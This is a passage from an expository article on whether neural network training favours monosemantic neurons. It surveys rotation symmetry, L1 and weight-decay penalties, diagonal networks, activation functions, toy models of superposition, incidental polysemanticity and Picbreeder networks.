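In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the argument applies to each of these neurons. Later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so they need no change. The argument holds for any depth and width, and with momentum or weight decay.

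Training a network this way does not by itself favour neurons that respond to a single input. If one dataset produces such neurons, a rotated copy of that dataset produces neurons that respond to the corresponding mixtures of inputs. Neurons can still align with individual inputs, but only because of something in the data, such as labels that depend on only one input.

The regression example shows how this differs from a preference for sparse weights. In suitably rotated coordinates, the input (2, 1) becomes (2.24, 0), and gradient descent from zero finds the weights (2.24, 0). These weights use only one coordinate, but they represent the same solution as before, so both versions predict 1 for a new input that was (0, 1) in the original coordinates. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights gives a prediction of 0 for that input in the original coordinates and 1 in the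 rotated ones, so that rule depends on the axes.

The argument fails for starting weights drawn uniformly from an interval, for L1 penalties and for optimisers such as Adam. In one two-dimensional task in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025), rotating the data by about 6 degrees changed the decision boundary learned with Adam from curved to straight.

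### What it costs to ignore the axes

If only a few inputs matter, a learner with no preference for the axes (a rotation-equivariant learner) needs more training data than one that favours them. Ng (2004) proved this in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* for tasks with $n$ inputs where the label is 1 if $x_1$ exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. A rotation-equivariant learner that can solve this task can solve every rotated version equally well, so it has to search among all directions in the input space instead of just the $n$ axes.

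| Task | Learners with the symmetry | Learners without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one relevant input among $n$ | At least proportional to $n$ for any rotation-equivariant learner | Proportional to $\log n$ for logistic regression with an L1 penalty |
| Decide which half of $2d$ inputs has the larger sum of squares | At least proportional to $d^2$ for any rotation-equivariant learner | A constant number for a two-layer convolutional network |
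| Distinguish two adjacent bright pixels from two with a gap between them, among $d$ pixels | At least $d/10$ for any learner that treats all orderings of the pixels alike | A constant number for a two-layer convolutional network |

The entries give the number of training examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Ng also compared the two penalties in logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels. With 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version kept a very low error even with 1,000 inputs. The L2 version's error rapidly approached 50%, no better than guessing.

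Li and colleagues use a simple task to show where the requirement for more data comes from. Each input has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 1 or −1, and the label is its sign, so taking the sign of the sum of the coordinates classifies every input correctly. After rotation, however, the learner can relate a test input to the training inputs only through their inner products. If it has seen fewer than half of the coordinates take a non-zero value, at least half of the test inputs have an inner product of zero with every training input. The learner cannot tell the positive inputs from the negative ones in this group, so it is wrong on at least a quarter of all test inputs.

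The other tasks in the table are from the same paper. For the sum-of-squares task, Li and colleagues use Gaussian inputs, whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the learner must distinguish the true rule from all its rotated copies. This family has on the order of $d^2$ independent angles, and each label supplies at most one bit. This single task is hard for every rotation-equivariant learner, whereas Ng's result leaves open that a task hard for one such learner might be easy for another. In experiments with a similar rule, based on whether the first or second colour channel of an image had the larger norm, convolutional networks consistently outperformed fully connected ones on both random inputs and photographs.

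The rotation argument does not apply to a convolutional network because each filter takes input from a small patch of neighbouring pixels and is reused across the image. That architecture specifies which coordinates are pixels and which pixels are neighbours. The pixel-pair task shows that singling out the axes is not enough. Adam and L1 penalties treat axes differently from other directions, but in a fully connected network neither contains information about which pixels are neighbours.

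All of these results concern accuracy on new data, so they do not measure whether people can read the neurons.

### Penalties on squared and absolute weights

As with the readout weights at the end of the previous section, an L1 penalty favours the aligned version of the two-unit encoder and weight decay is neutral. If the hidden layer turns by an angle $\theta$, two of the encoder's four weights have size $|\cos\theta|$ and two have size $|\sin\theta|$. Their squares add up to 2 at every angle, while their absolute values add up to

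$$2\,(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|),$$

which is 2 when the encoder is aligned and about 2.83 at 45 degrees. Even a turn of one degree away from alignment raises the sum of absolute values by 0.03, so the L1 penalty has a sharp minimum there.

However, the L1 penalty favours the coordinates the data are given in, whether or not they correspond to concepts. If a dataset contained the scaled sum and difference of $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead of the two numbers, the penalty would favour units that copy the sum and the difference. For images, it would favour neurons that take input from few pixels, and an individual pixel rarely corresponds to a concept.

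Weight decay has a stronger effect in ReLU networks than in the linear example. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025) analyse it in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*. Consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $\alpha$. Among the rescalings that leave the output unchanged, the one with the smallest penalty makes $\alpha$ as large as the length of $w$, and then

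$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \alpha^2\big) = \lVert w\rVert\,|\alpha|.$$

The total penalty becomes a sum of lengths, one per neuron, which statisticians call a group LASSO. It can set all of a neuron's weights to zero, just as an L1 penalty can set single weights to zero. But a vector's length does not depend on its direction, so the penalty does not favour neurons that depend on only one input.

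For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Kim and colleagues show that training with weight decay can only end with incoming weights in a finite set of directions, which the data determine. This removes most of the freedom in the directions, but rotating the inputs rotates the whole set. Networks with spare neurons can still change the solution, for example by splitting one neuron into two that point in the same direction and dividing its output between them in any proportion, without increasing the regularized loss.

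### Diagonal networks, where gradient descent does favour the axes

Gradient descent can produce sparse weights without an L1 penalty if the architecture already treats the inputs separately. In a *diagonal linear network*, each input has its own hidden units, which receive nothing from the other inputs. Woodworth and colleagues studied a version in which the coefficient of input $i$ is

$$\beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2,$$

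and all the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$. The model starts with zero predictions and can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression. With the same data, the same predictions are therefore optimal, but gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ can choose a different one.

The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$, so $u_i$ grows exponentially while the error lasts. In the regression example with input (2, 1), the growth rate for the first input is always twice that for the second. If $\alpha$ is tiny, both weights must grow by a large factor before they affect the prediction. By then the first is far ahead, and the error disappears before the second catches up.

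Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for infinitesimally small steps, gradient descent picks the solution that fits the data with the smallest value of

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

$q(z)$ is approximately $z^2/4$ for small $z$, so a large start gives the L2 solution. It grows only slightly faster than $|z|$ for large $z$, so a very small start gives the L1 solution. The formula gives these results for the example.

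| Starting value $\alpha$ | Solution | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.016) | 2.51 |

The bias can be much weaker than this. If the training input were (1.1, 1) instead of (2, 1), the two growth rates would be nearly equal, and halving an already small second coefficient would require starting weights about 45 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues show that approaching the L1 solution can require an exponentially small $\alpha$ in a network of depth two, whereas a polynomially small one is enough at depth three or more. They also report that standard starting weights in deep ReLU networks lie near the border between the two types of behaviour, so ordinary training need not show the full bias produced by small starting weights.

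The solution also depends on the balance of the starting weights and the length of training. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that an imbalance between the starting weights within a unit makes a diagonal network behave more like one that started with large weights, even if the overall scale is small. For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that training for long enough produces the same bias as starting with small weights, whatever the starting scale.

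When only $r$ of $d$ inputs are relevant, a diagonal network with small initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to about $r\log d$, while one with large initial weights needs a number proportional to $d$. This resembles the gap Ng found between L1 and L2 penalties, although the loss here has no penalty. The preference for the axes comes from the network's diagonal structure. For a wide linear network with full matrices, Woodworth and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for the singular values of the product of the matrices instead of the coefficients. Small initial weights then lead to few non-zero singular values, which is the low-rank bias again, with no preference for any axis.

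### How ReLU and tanh neurons specialise

With a nonlinear hidden layer, the activation function affects which inputs a neuron learns from. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Their simplest task had four clusters of random inputs, two in each of two classes. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the classes apart and tracked each hidden neuron's incoming weights.

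Both kinds of network learned the classes well. Nearly all the tanh neurons came to respond to the difference between the classes and lost most of their sensitivity to differences within a class. Some ReLU neurons also responded to the class difference, while others became selective for one cluster within a class, often strengthening a preference they had by chance at the start.

The update rule explains the difference. With the outgoing weights held fixed, a neuron's incoming weights change by

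$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w^{T}x_i)\, x_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ combines the error on input $i$ with the neuron's outgoing weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose that two inputs from the same class produce weighted sums of 2 and −0.2 in a neuron. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for the input with the sum of 2 and 0 for the other, so the neuron learns only from the input that already activates it. For tanh, the slopes are about 0.07 and 0.96, so the neuron learns mostly from the input it has neglected, and the two responses become more equal.

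Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by modifying the ReLU so that it also levelled off at 1, and the modified networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Moving the ReLU's kink away from zero had only a modest effect, which suggests that levelling off on both sides matters more than the function's shape near zero. The difference between ReLU and tanh also appeared in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on photographs, though its size varied.

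Alleman and colleagues describe the tanh representations as more disentangled, but that does not mean they are axis-aligned. One of their measures is whether a label changes the hidden activations in the same direction regardless of the other variables. Rotating the activations would not change the score, so a high score is possible whether or not individual neurons line up with individual variables.

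Whether a single neuron is monosemantic depends on what counts as a concept. In a version of the task with two yes-or-no labels, each of the four clusters had its own combination of labels. About half of the ReLU neurons, those connected to both outputs, became selective mainly for one cluster. Such a neuron is monosemantic if the concepts are the clusters, but it mixes two concepts if they are the labels.

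### Mixed selectivity as the fastest route to a low loss

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to combinations of several variables. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of why ReLU networks might learn such neurons even when more specialised ones could solve the task. For any one input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear network with some neurons switched off, so the paper describes it as a set of linear pathways, each with a gate that opens for certain inputs. Each pathway learns only from the examples that open its gate, and it learns faster when those examples contain a stronger relationship between inputs and outputs.

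They first applied this to a task with four examples. Two coordinates of each input had an exclusive-or structure, which no straight boundary can separate, but a third coordinate separated the classes with a gap of $2\Delta$. The network could use two pathways, one for each class, or four, one for each example. The learning curve of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units matched whichever arrangement learned faster. The faster arrangement changed at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. For smaller positive values of $\Delta$, the network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a straight one would still have worked.

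A larger task allowed more mixing. Given an object and one of three contexts, the network had to output the object's properties, some of which applied in every context and others in only one. Analysis of the trained ReLU network found context-dependent pathways that were each active in two of the three contexts, rather than the modules a person might design, with one for the shared properties and one for each context. Each pathway also contributed to the properties of all three contexts, which created errors that the other pathways learned to cancel.

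Jarvis and colleagues attribute this to learning speed. A pathway active in two contexts receives more examples than one active in a single context, so it reduces the loss faster. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened the bias towards reusing neurons. The resulting representation is structured, but a researcher who looks at one pathway alone would find it contributing to properties that do not apply in the current context.

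This mechanism differs from the opposition claim because it depends on how quickly the loss falls and does not require the modular solution to end training with a higher loss. The theory assumes that the weights line up with the main directions of correlation in the data, and its full mathematical solution also requires these directions to be compatible across the pathways. The context task uses an idealised input with one coordinate for each object and one for each context, so its results cannot establish how strong the bias is in a network trained on text or images.

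## Small experiments where the loss rewards, ignores or penalises one-concept neurons

In the context task that Jarvis and colleagues studied, mixed pathways came to dominate because they learned faster. Researchers can use toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data, to test the stronger possibility that mixing gives a lower loss even at the end of training. Because they generate the data, they know the concepts in advance. Each input number stands for one concept, called a feature in this literature.

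### When sparse features outnumber the dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze $n$ features into $m$ hidden dimensions and then recover them. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high $S$ means *sparse* features, which are rarely present. The hidden layer is linear and the output has a ReLU:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

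The loss is the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Without the output ReLU, sharing dimensions never pays. Adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of that version as roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second, which they call interference, rises when directions overlap. With more features than dimensions, a linear network does best to keep the most important ones at right angles and drop the rest.

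If only one feature is present and another points in the opposite direction, the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it. A negative bias can let the ReLU remove small positive interference too.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can set $W = (1, 0)$, which dedicates the dimension to the first feature, or $W = (1, -1)$, which is the shared unit $h = x_1 - x_2$ from the first section. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present. If the dedicated network uses its bias to output the average value of the missing feature, and the shared network has no biases, the expected losses are

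$$L_{\text{dedicated}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad L_{\text{shared}} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

The dedicated network makes a large error whenever the feature it does not represent is present, while the shared network makes errors only when both features are present, which is much less common if the features are sparse.

| How often each feature is present | Loss with a dedicated dimension | Loss with a shared dimension |
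|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses cross at $p = 4/7$, or about 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, they cross at 16%, because dropping it adds less to the loss.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The networks ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored both features in opposite directions, with abrupt transitions between these outcomes. The researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with physics. The best configuration jumps from one arrangement to another, and the lowest achievable loss has a kink at the border.

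A larger network, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, behaved similarly. When every feature was always present, it stored the five most important ones at right angles. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, first in opposite pairs and then in more crowded arrangements. Eventually the most important ones shared dimensions too. This is the clearest support for the claim that the loss can penalise one-concept neurons. A network with one feature per dimension can store only 5 of the 20 features, and when features are sparse, dropping the other 15 raises the loss more than the interference from sharing dimensions does.

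### Dimensions as a budget

The account in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats the dimensions of a layer as a budget that training divides among the features. The *capacity* of feature $i$ is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and three spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have 2/3 each. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

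At the lowest loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss further. Two features can therefore each have a fraction of a dimension only if a little more capacity for either would reduce the loss by the same amount. If a feature already has a whole dimension and more capacity would still reduce the loss more there than elsewhere, it keeps that dimension to itself. If even the first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss less for a feature than for the others, that feature gets none.

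Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity is worth more than the one before, the best policy is to give whole dimensions to some features and nothing to the rest. The paper works out when this happens in a model where the correct output is $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, each neuron squares its weighted input, and the network adds up the squares. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With two features and one neuron, the neuron computes

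$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2 = w_1^2x_1^2 + w_2^2x_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,x_1x_2.$$

The last term is the cost of sharing, because the correct output contains no product of the two features.

How much this term matters depends on the *kurtosis* $k$ of the features, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 3 for a Gaussian. Sparse features have high kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally large. For two independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and importance 1, the paper's formula gives a loss of $k - 1$ for a neuron devoted to one feature and $4(k-1)/(k+1)$ for a neuron that splits its capacity evenly. Splitting gives the lower loss exactly when $k$ is greater than 3.

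For features spread uniformly over an interval, $k$ is 1.8, and the dedicated neuron has a loss of 0.8, compared with 1.14 for the shared neuron. For features that are zero 90% of the time and otherwise Gaussian, $k$ is 30, and the shared neuron has the lower loss, 3.7 compared with 29.

Features with different importances can also share dimensions. A feature with kurtosis $k$ gets part of a dimension if its importance lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ depends on how many dimensions are available. This range is empty for a Gaussian. For a kurtosis of 30, the top of the range is 14.5 times the bottom. The formulas are specific to this model, but in the paper's experiments with other activation functions, greater sparsity also led to more sharing.

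### When a dedicated dimension is also a neuron

In all of these models, a feature that is common or important enough gets its own dimension, but not necessarily its own neuron. The hidden layer of the model with the output ReLU is linear, so rotating it leaves every output unchanged. The loss rewards the network for keeping its most important features at right angles, but ignores whether their directions line up with the neuron axes.

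A capacity of 1 describes a direction and does not imply a monosemantic neuron, even in the network whose neurons square their inputs. That network adds up all its neurons with the same weight, and their sum is $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$, the squared length of a vector, which rotation does not change. The network therefore has no preferred axes, even though every neuron has an activation function.

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well. They used 10 features and 5 neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. For each network they displayed, they trained 1,000 and picked the one with the lowest loss, so the results are better evidence of what the loss favours than of what a typical training run produces.

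| How often each feature is present | Network with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron represents one feature |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons represent one feature each, and the other two share three features |
| About 15% | Two neurons represent one feature each, and the other three share five |
| About 12% | One neuron represents one feature, and the other four share six |
| 5% to 8% | All five neurons share eight features |
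| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

The top row is a case where the loss rewards one-concept neurons. However, a network that only has to copy its inputs does not need a ReLU in its hidden layer, and training will avoid the ReLU's effect where possible, as it did in the networks with hidden biases. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Features now range from −1 to 1, and two neurons can compute one feature's absolute value exactly, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

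The axes matter here because $|x_1|$ has a kink wherever $x_1$ is zero, whatever the other inputs are. A hidden ReLU neuron has its kink where its weighted sum is zero, so a neuron that mixes $x_1$ with $x_2$ has its kink in the wrong place. The output ReLU cannot provide the missing kink, since it is flat on one side and $|x_1|$ rises on both. An exact solution therefore needs, for each feature, at least one neuron that responds to that feature alone.

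With 100 features and only 40 neurons, the network could not represent every feature exactly. All its neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present in at least 30% of inputs. A few became slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. Between those two frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while others combined many unimportant features.

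### Cross-entropy, squared error and the readout

Most toy models use squared error, but language models use *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) analysed the neurons of a one-layer transformer and argued that cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition.

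Suppose that four contexts, A to D, are equally common and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, and has to give the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each when it is off. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the answer to two tokens.

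| Neuron is on for | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ | 0.5 |
| A and B | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy rewards information about the next token, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. A neuron that switches on for half of the inputs provides a full bit, while one that responds only to a rare context is nearly always off and provides very little. The polysemantic neuron does not involve superposition, because no later layer could use its activation to tell A from B.

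Squared error neither rewards nor penalises one-concept neurons in this example. Linda and Phil argue on the forum LessWrong that this is a general problem and that squared error is an unusually bad choice for toy models of superposition. They trained linear networks to compress $T$ features into $D$ dimensions and recover them, usually with exactly one feature active at a time. The networks trained on squared error arranged their features with no consistent pattern. Replacing the square with a fourth power, or using cross-entropy, produced clear patterns in the networks with one active feature. Linda and Phil conjecture that when one feature is active, squared error is the same for every encoder that uses all $D$ dimensions.

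A short argument supports the conjecture. If the encoder is $E$ and the decoder is $M$, the outputs for the $T$ possible inputs are the columns of $ME$, so $ME$ should be as close as possible to the identity matrix. The rows of $E$ span only $D$ dimensions, so the best decoder makes $ME$ the projection onto their span. The total squared error is then $T - D$, whichever $D$-dimensional space the rows span, and the average per input is $1 - D/T$.

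Representing three features in two dimensions shows why the exponent in the loss matters. A network without biases can represent two of the features perfectly and drop the third, or place all three 120 degrees apart. With a linear readout and the best scaling, the second arrangement outputs 2/3 for the feature that is present and −1/3 for each of the others, so all three outputs are off by 1/3.

| Readout and loss | Dropping one feature | Triangle |
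|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared error | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Linear, fourth power of the error | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| ReLU, squared error | 1/3 | 0 |

Under squared error, a single error of 1 in a third of cases gives the same average loss as three errors of 1/3 in every case. Under the fourth power, the single large error gives a much higher average loss. The last row shows why Elhage and colleagues found superposition with squared error. Their output ReLU removes the negative interference, so the triangle reproduces every input exactly.

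Linda and Phil also think *Toy Models of Superposition* avoided plain squared error because that loss did not work. The importance weights cannot explain the two groups' disagreement, though, because Elhage and colleagues also found superposition among 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The groups disagree mainly because they used different readouts. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same contrast for two features that share one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variance, while a linear one can recover at most half.

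When the loss neither rewards nor penalises one-concept neurons, a small additional pressure can decide the outcome. Linda added noise to the inputs of a network trained to compute many small functions with fewer neurons. She expected a compromise between suppressing the noise and keeping the functions distinguishable, but the network used close to the minimum number of neurons for each function because squared error did not reward spreading the functions across more neurons.

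### Minima with different neurons and nearly the same loss

The results so far concern which network has the lowest loss, but Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, asked which of several good solutions training finds. Their main task was to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, each a fixed random mixture of all the features. The network had one hidden layer, usually with 1,024 ReLU neurons, enough for two per feature. Each feature was present in one example out of 64, so each example contained about eight features.

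The experiments measured how monosemantic a neuron is by switching on one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. A neuron that responds to only two features, equally, scores 0.5. A neuron counted as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced very different networks. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, another 5 had two, and the remaining 4 had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. The final losses were nearly the same, though slightly lower for the more monosemantic networks.

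The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suggested a more reliable way to produce them. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive when the signal for its feature is weak, and a weak signal is usually interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases at around −1. This made the whole layer inactive at first, so they added a weight decay that slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons became active and learning could start. They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks were minima of the original loss. With this method, most features got their own neuron at every learning rate they tried.

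To compare the losses, they trained networks of different widths from ordinary and from negative starting biases.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|---|
| Recover 512 features | 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| Recover 512 features | 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| Recover 512 features | More than 512 | Slightly lower |
| Absolute values of differences between features | 2,048 | Lower |

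On the absolute-value task, the networks compared differed in learning rate and ended up with different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Getting mostly monosemantic networks there required a high learning rate or a slower decay in addition to negative starting biases. In a third task, where the output was a different random mixture of the same features, negative biases again produced about one monosemantic neuron per feature.

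In these results, the loss is only roughly indifferent to whether neurons are monosemantic. With fewer than one neuron per feature, it is either neutral or slightly against monosemantic neurons, as the capacity account would suggest. With more than one, it slightly favours them, but training from ordinary starting biases at a low learning rate still produced polysemantic networks. The number of monosemantic neurons hardly changed after the loss stopped falling, so Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that the two kinds of solution lie in separate valleys of the loss. If they do, gradient descent is unlikely to reach the valley with the slightly lower loss, because the path to it leads uphill.

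Even the cleanest networks kept about as many polysemantic neurons as they had inputs (33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Each of these neurons responded to nearly every input, but their combined function was easy to describe. Together they acted almost like a linear layer, adding a small correction to every feature's output.

The effect of sparsity was also the opposite of that in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiment, where common features had the cleanest neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found almost no monosemantic neurons when each feature was present in a quarter of the examples. The results differ because Elhage and colleagues gave their network the features themselves, while Jermyn and colleagues gave theirs 64 mixtures of the features. When around 128 features are present at once, those mixtures no longer contain enough information to separate them.

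### Sharing that begins by chance

Polysemantic neurons can appear even when the loss has no use for them and there are plenty of neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to the random starting weights. Their research post *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism in a network like the one with the output ReLU, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features, no biases, and only one feature present in each example. They also add an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. The loss is

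$$L = \sum_i\Big[\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Big],$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

At the start, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of each weight then changes at the rate

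$$\big(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda.$$

The first term is proportional to the weight and the second is the same for all weights, so large weights grow while small ones shrink. For example, if the squared length of $W_i$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. The threshold rises as $W_i$ approaches its full length, until a single weight remains. The neuron that happens to start with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing it.

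Two features can have their largest starting weight at the same neuron. With $m$ neurons, the probability of this for any given pair is $1/m$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them soon loses its place at that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features apart and the neuron ends up representing both. This happens half the time, so for $n$ features the expected number of shared neurons is

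$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. It predicts 64 shared neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. If collisions are independent, only about 2% of training runs would produce no shared neurons even with 16 times as many neurons as features. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons.

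In this model, a pair of features has exactly the same squared error and L1 penalty whether each feature has its own neuron or the two share one, at opposite ends. Without the L1 penalty, the neuron axes would have no special meaning. The penalty lines the features up with those axes, as the previous section suggests it would, but it does not limit each axis to one feature.

The indifference depends on the training data never containing two features at once. When both features at a shared neuron are present, they cancel, as in the network with one hidden unit. A reader predicted in a comment on the post that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes appeared together. The reply was that the assumption does matter but is fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, and that an experiment should vary how often they do.

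Adding neurons, the obvious remedy for superposition, is an inefficient way to prevent this kind of sharing because the number required grows with the square of the number of features. *Incidental polysemanticity* instead suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and resuming training, in the hope that each copy will specialise in one feature.

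### From toy models to large networks

Applying these results to a language model would require knowing how many features it has, how often each occurs and how much each matters to the loss. Researchers can choose these quantities in a toy model, but in a real model they would first have to discover the features. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many language-model features are extremely sparse. For example, a person with a modest public profile probably appears in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If so, the toy models predict that features will share neurons heavily. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results generalise to real networks, and they think the neat geometric arrangements may be partly a quirk of their model.

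The toy models reproduce some patterns seen in large networks. Clean and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer, and many neurons respond strongly to one feature and weakly to others. These similarities don't establish the cause, because rotation, cross-entropy and chance overlap can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether anyone could tell necessary sharing from incidental sharing by examining only the trained network, and which is more common in practice.

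When features share dimensions, the connections between them also overlap, so a feature acquires weak connections to things it has nothing to do with. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful connections were strong in both networks, but the spurious connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the connections between features and output tokens in two one-layer language models.

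The toy network matched the language model better when Olah and colleagues stopped its training early. In the language model, some useful connections were as weak as the spurious ones, and the first toy network did not reproduce this. A second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, did reproduce it, but only for some choices of task, and the match disappeared when training ran to completion. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

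## Networks that compute the same thing with different internals

Jermyn and colleagues found networks with nearly the same loss and very different neurons. A stricter comparison also holds the outputs fixed, so any remaining difference must be inside the networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture has its own small network, which computes every pixel's colour from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site made the next 15 by randomly changing the networks behind the chosen pictures. The networks started small and grew, because a change could add a neuron or a connection as well as alter a weight. Visitors could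 also publish a picture for others to breed further.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect. Each hidden neuron has one activation per pixel, so its activations also form a picture, which shows the neuron's response to every possible input.

Kumar and colleagues chose pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each bred network into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. The conversion was necessary because gradient descent failed on the skull network's original, irregular wiring from all three random starts they tried. They then kept the layered architecture, replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network by gradient descent to reproduce its picture. After 100,000 steps, the new networks' pictures looked identical to the originals.

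In this design, the trained network could have the same weights as the bred network, and those weights have zero loss because the target picture is the bred network's own output. The opposition claim is therefore false for this task. Gradient descent could have reached the bred solution without losing any accuracy, but it reached a different one.

The skull is nearly symmetric from left to right. In the bred network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides match only in the output layer, and many of the hidden neurons have fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull.

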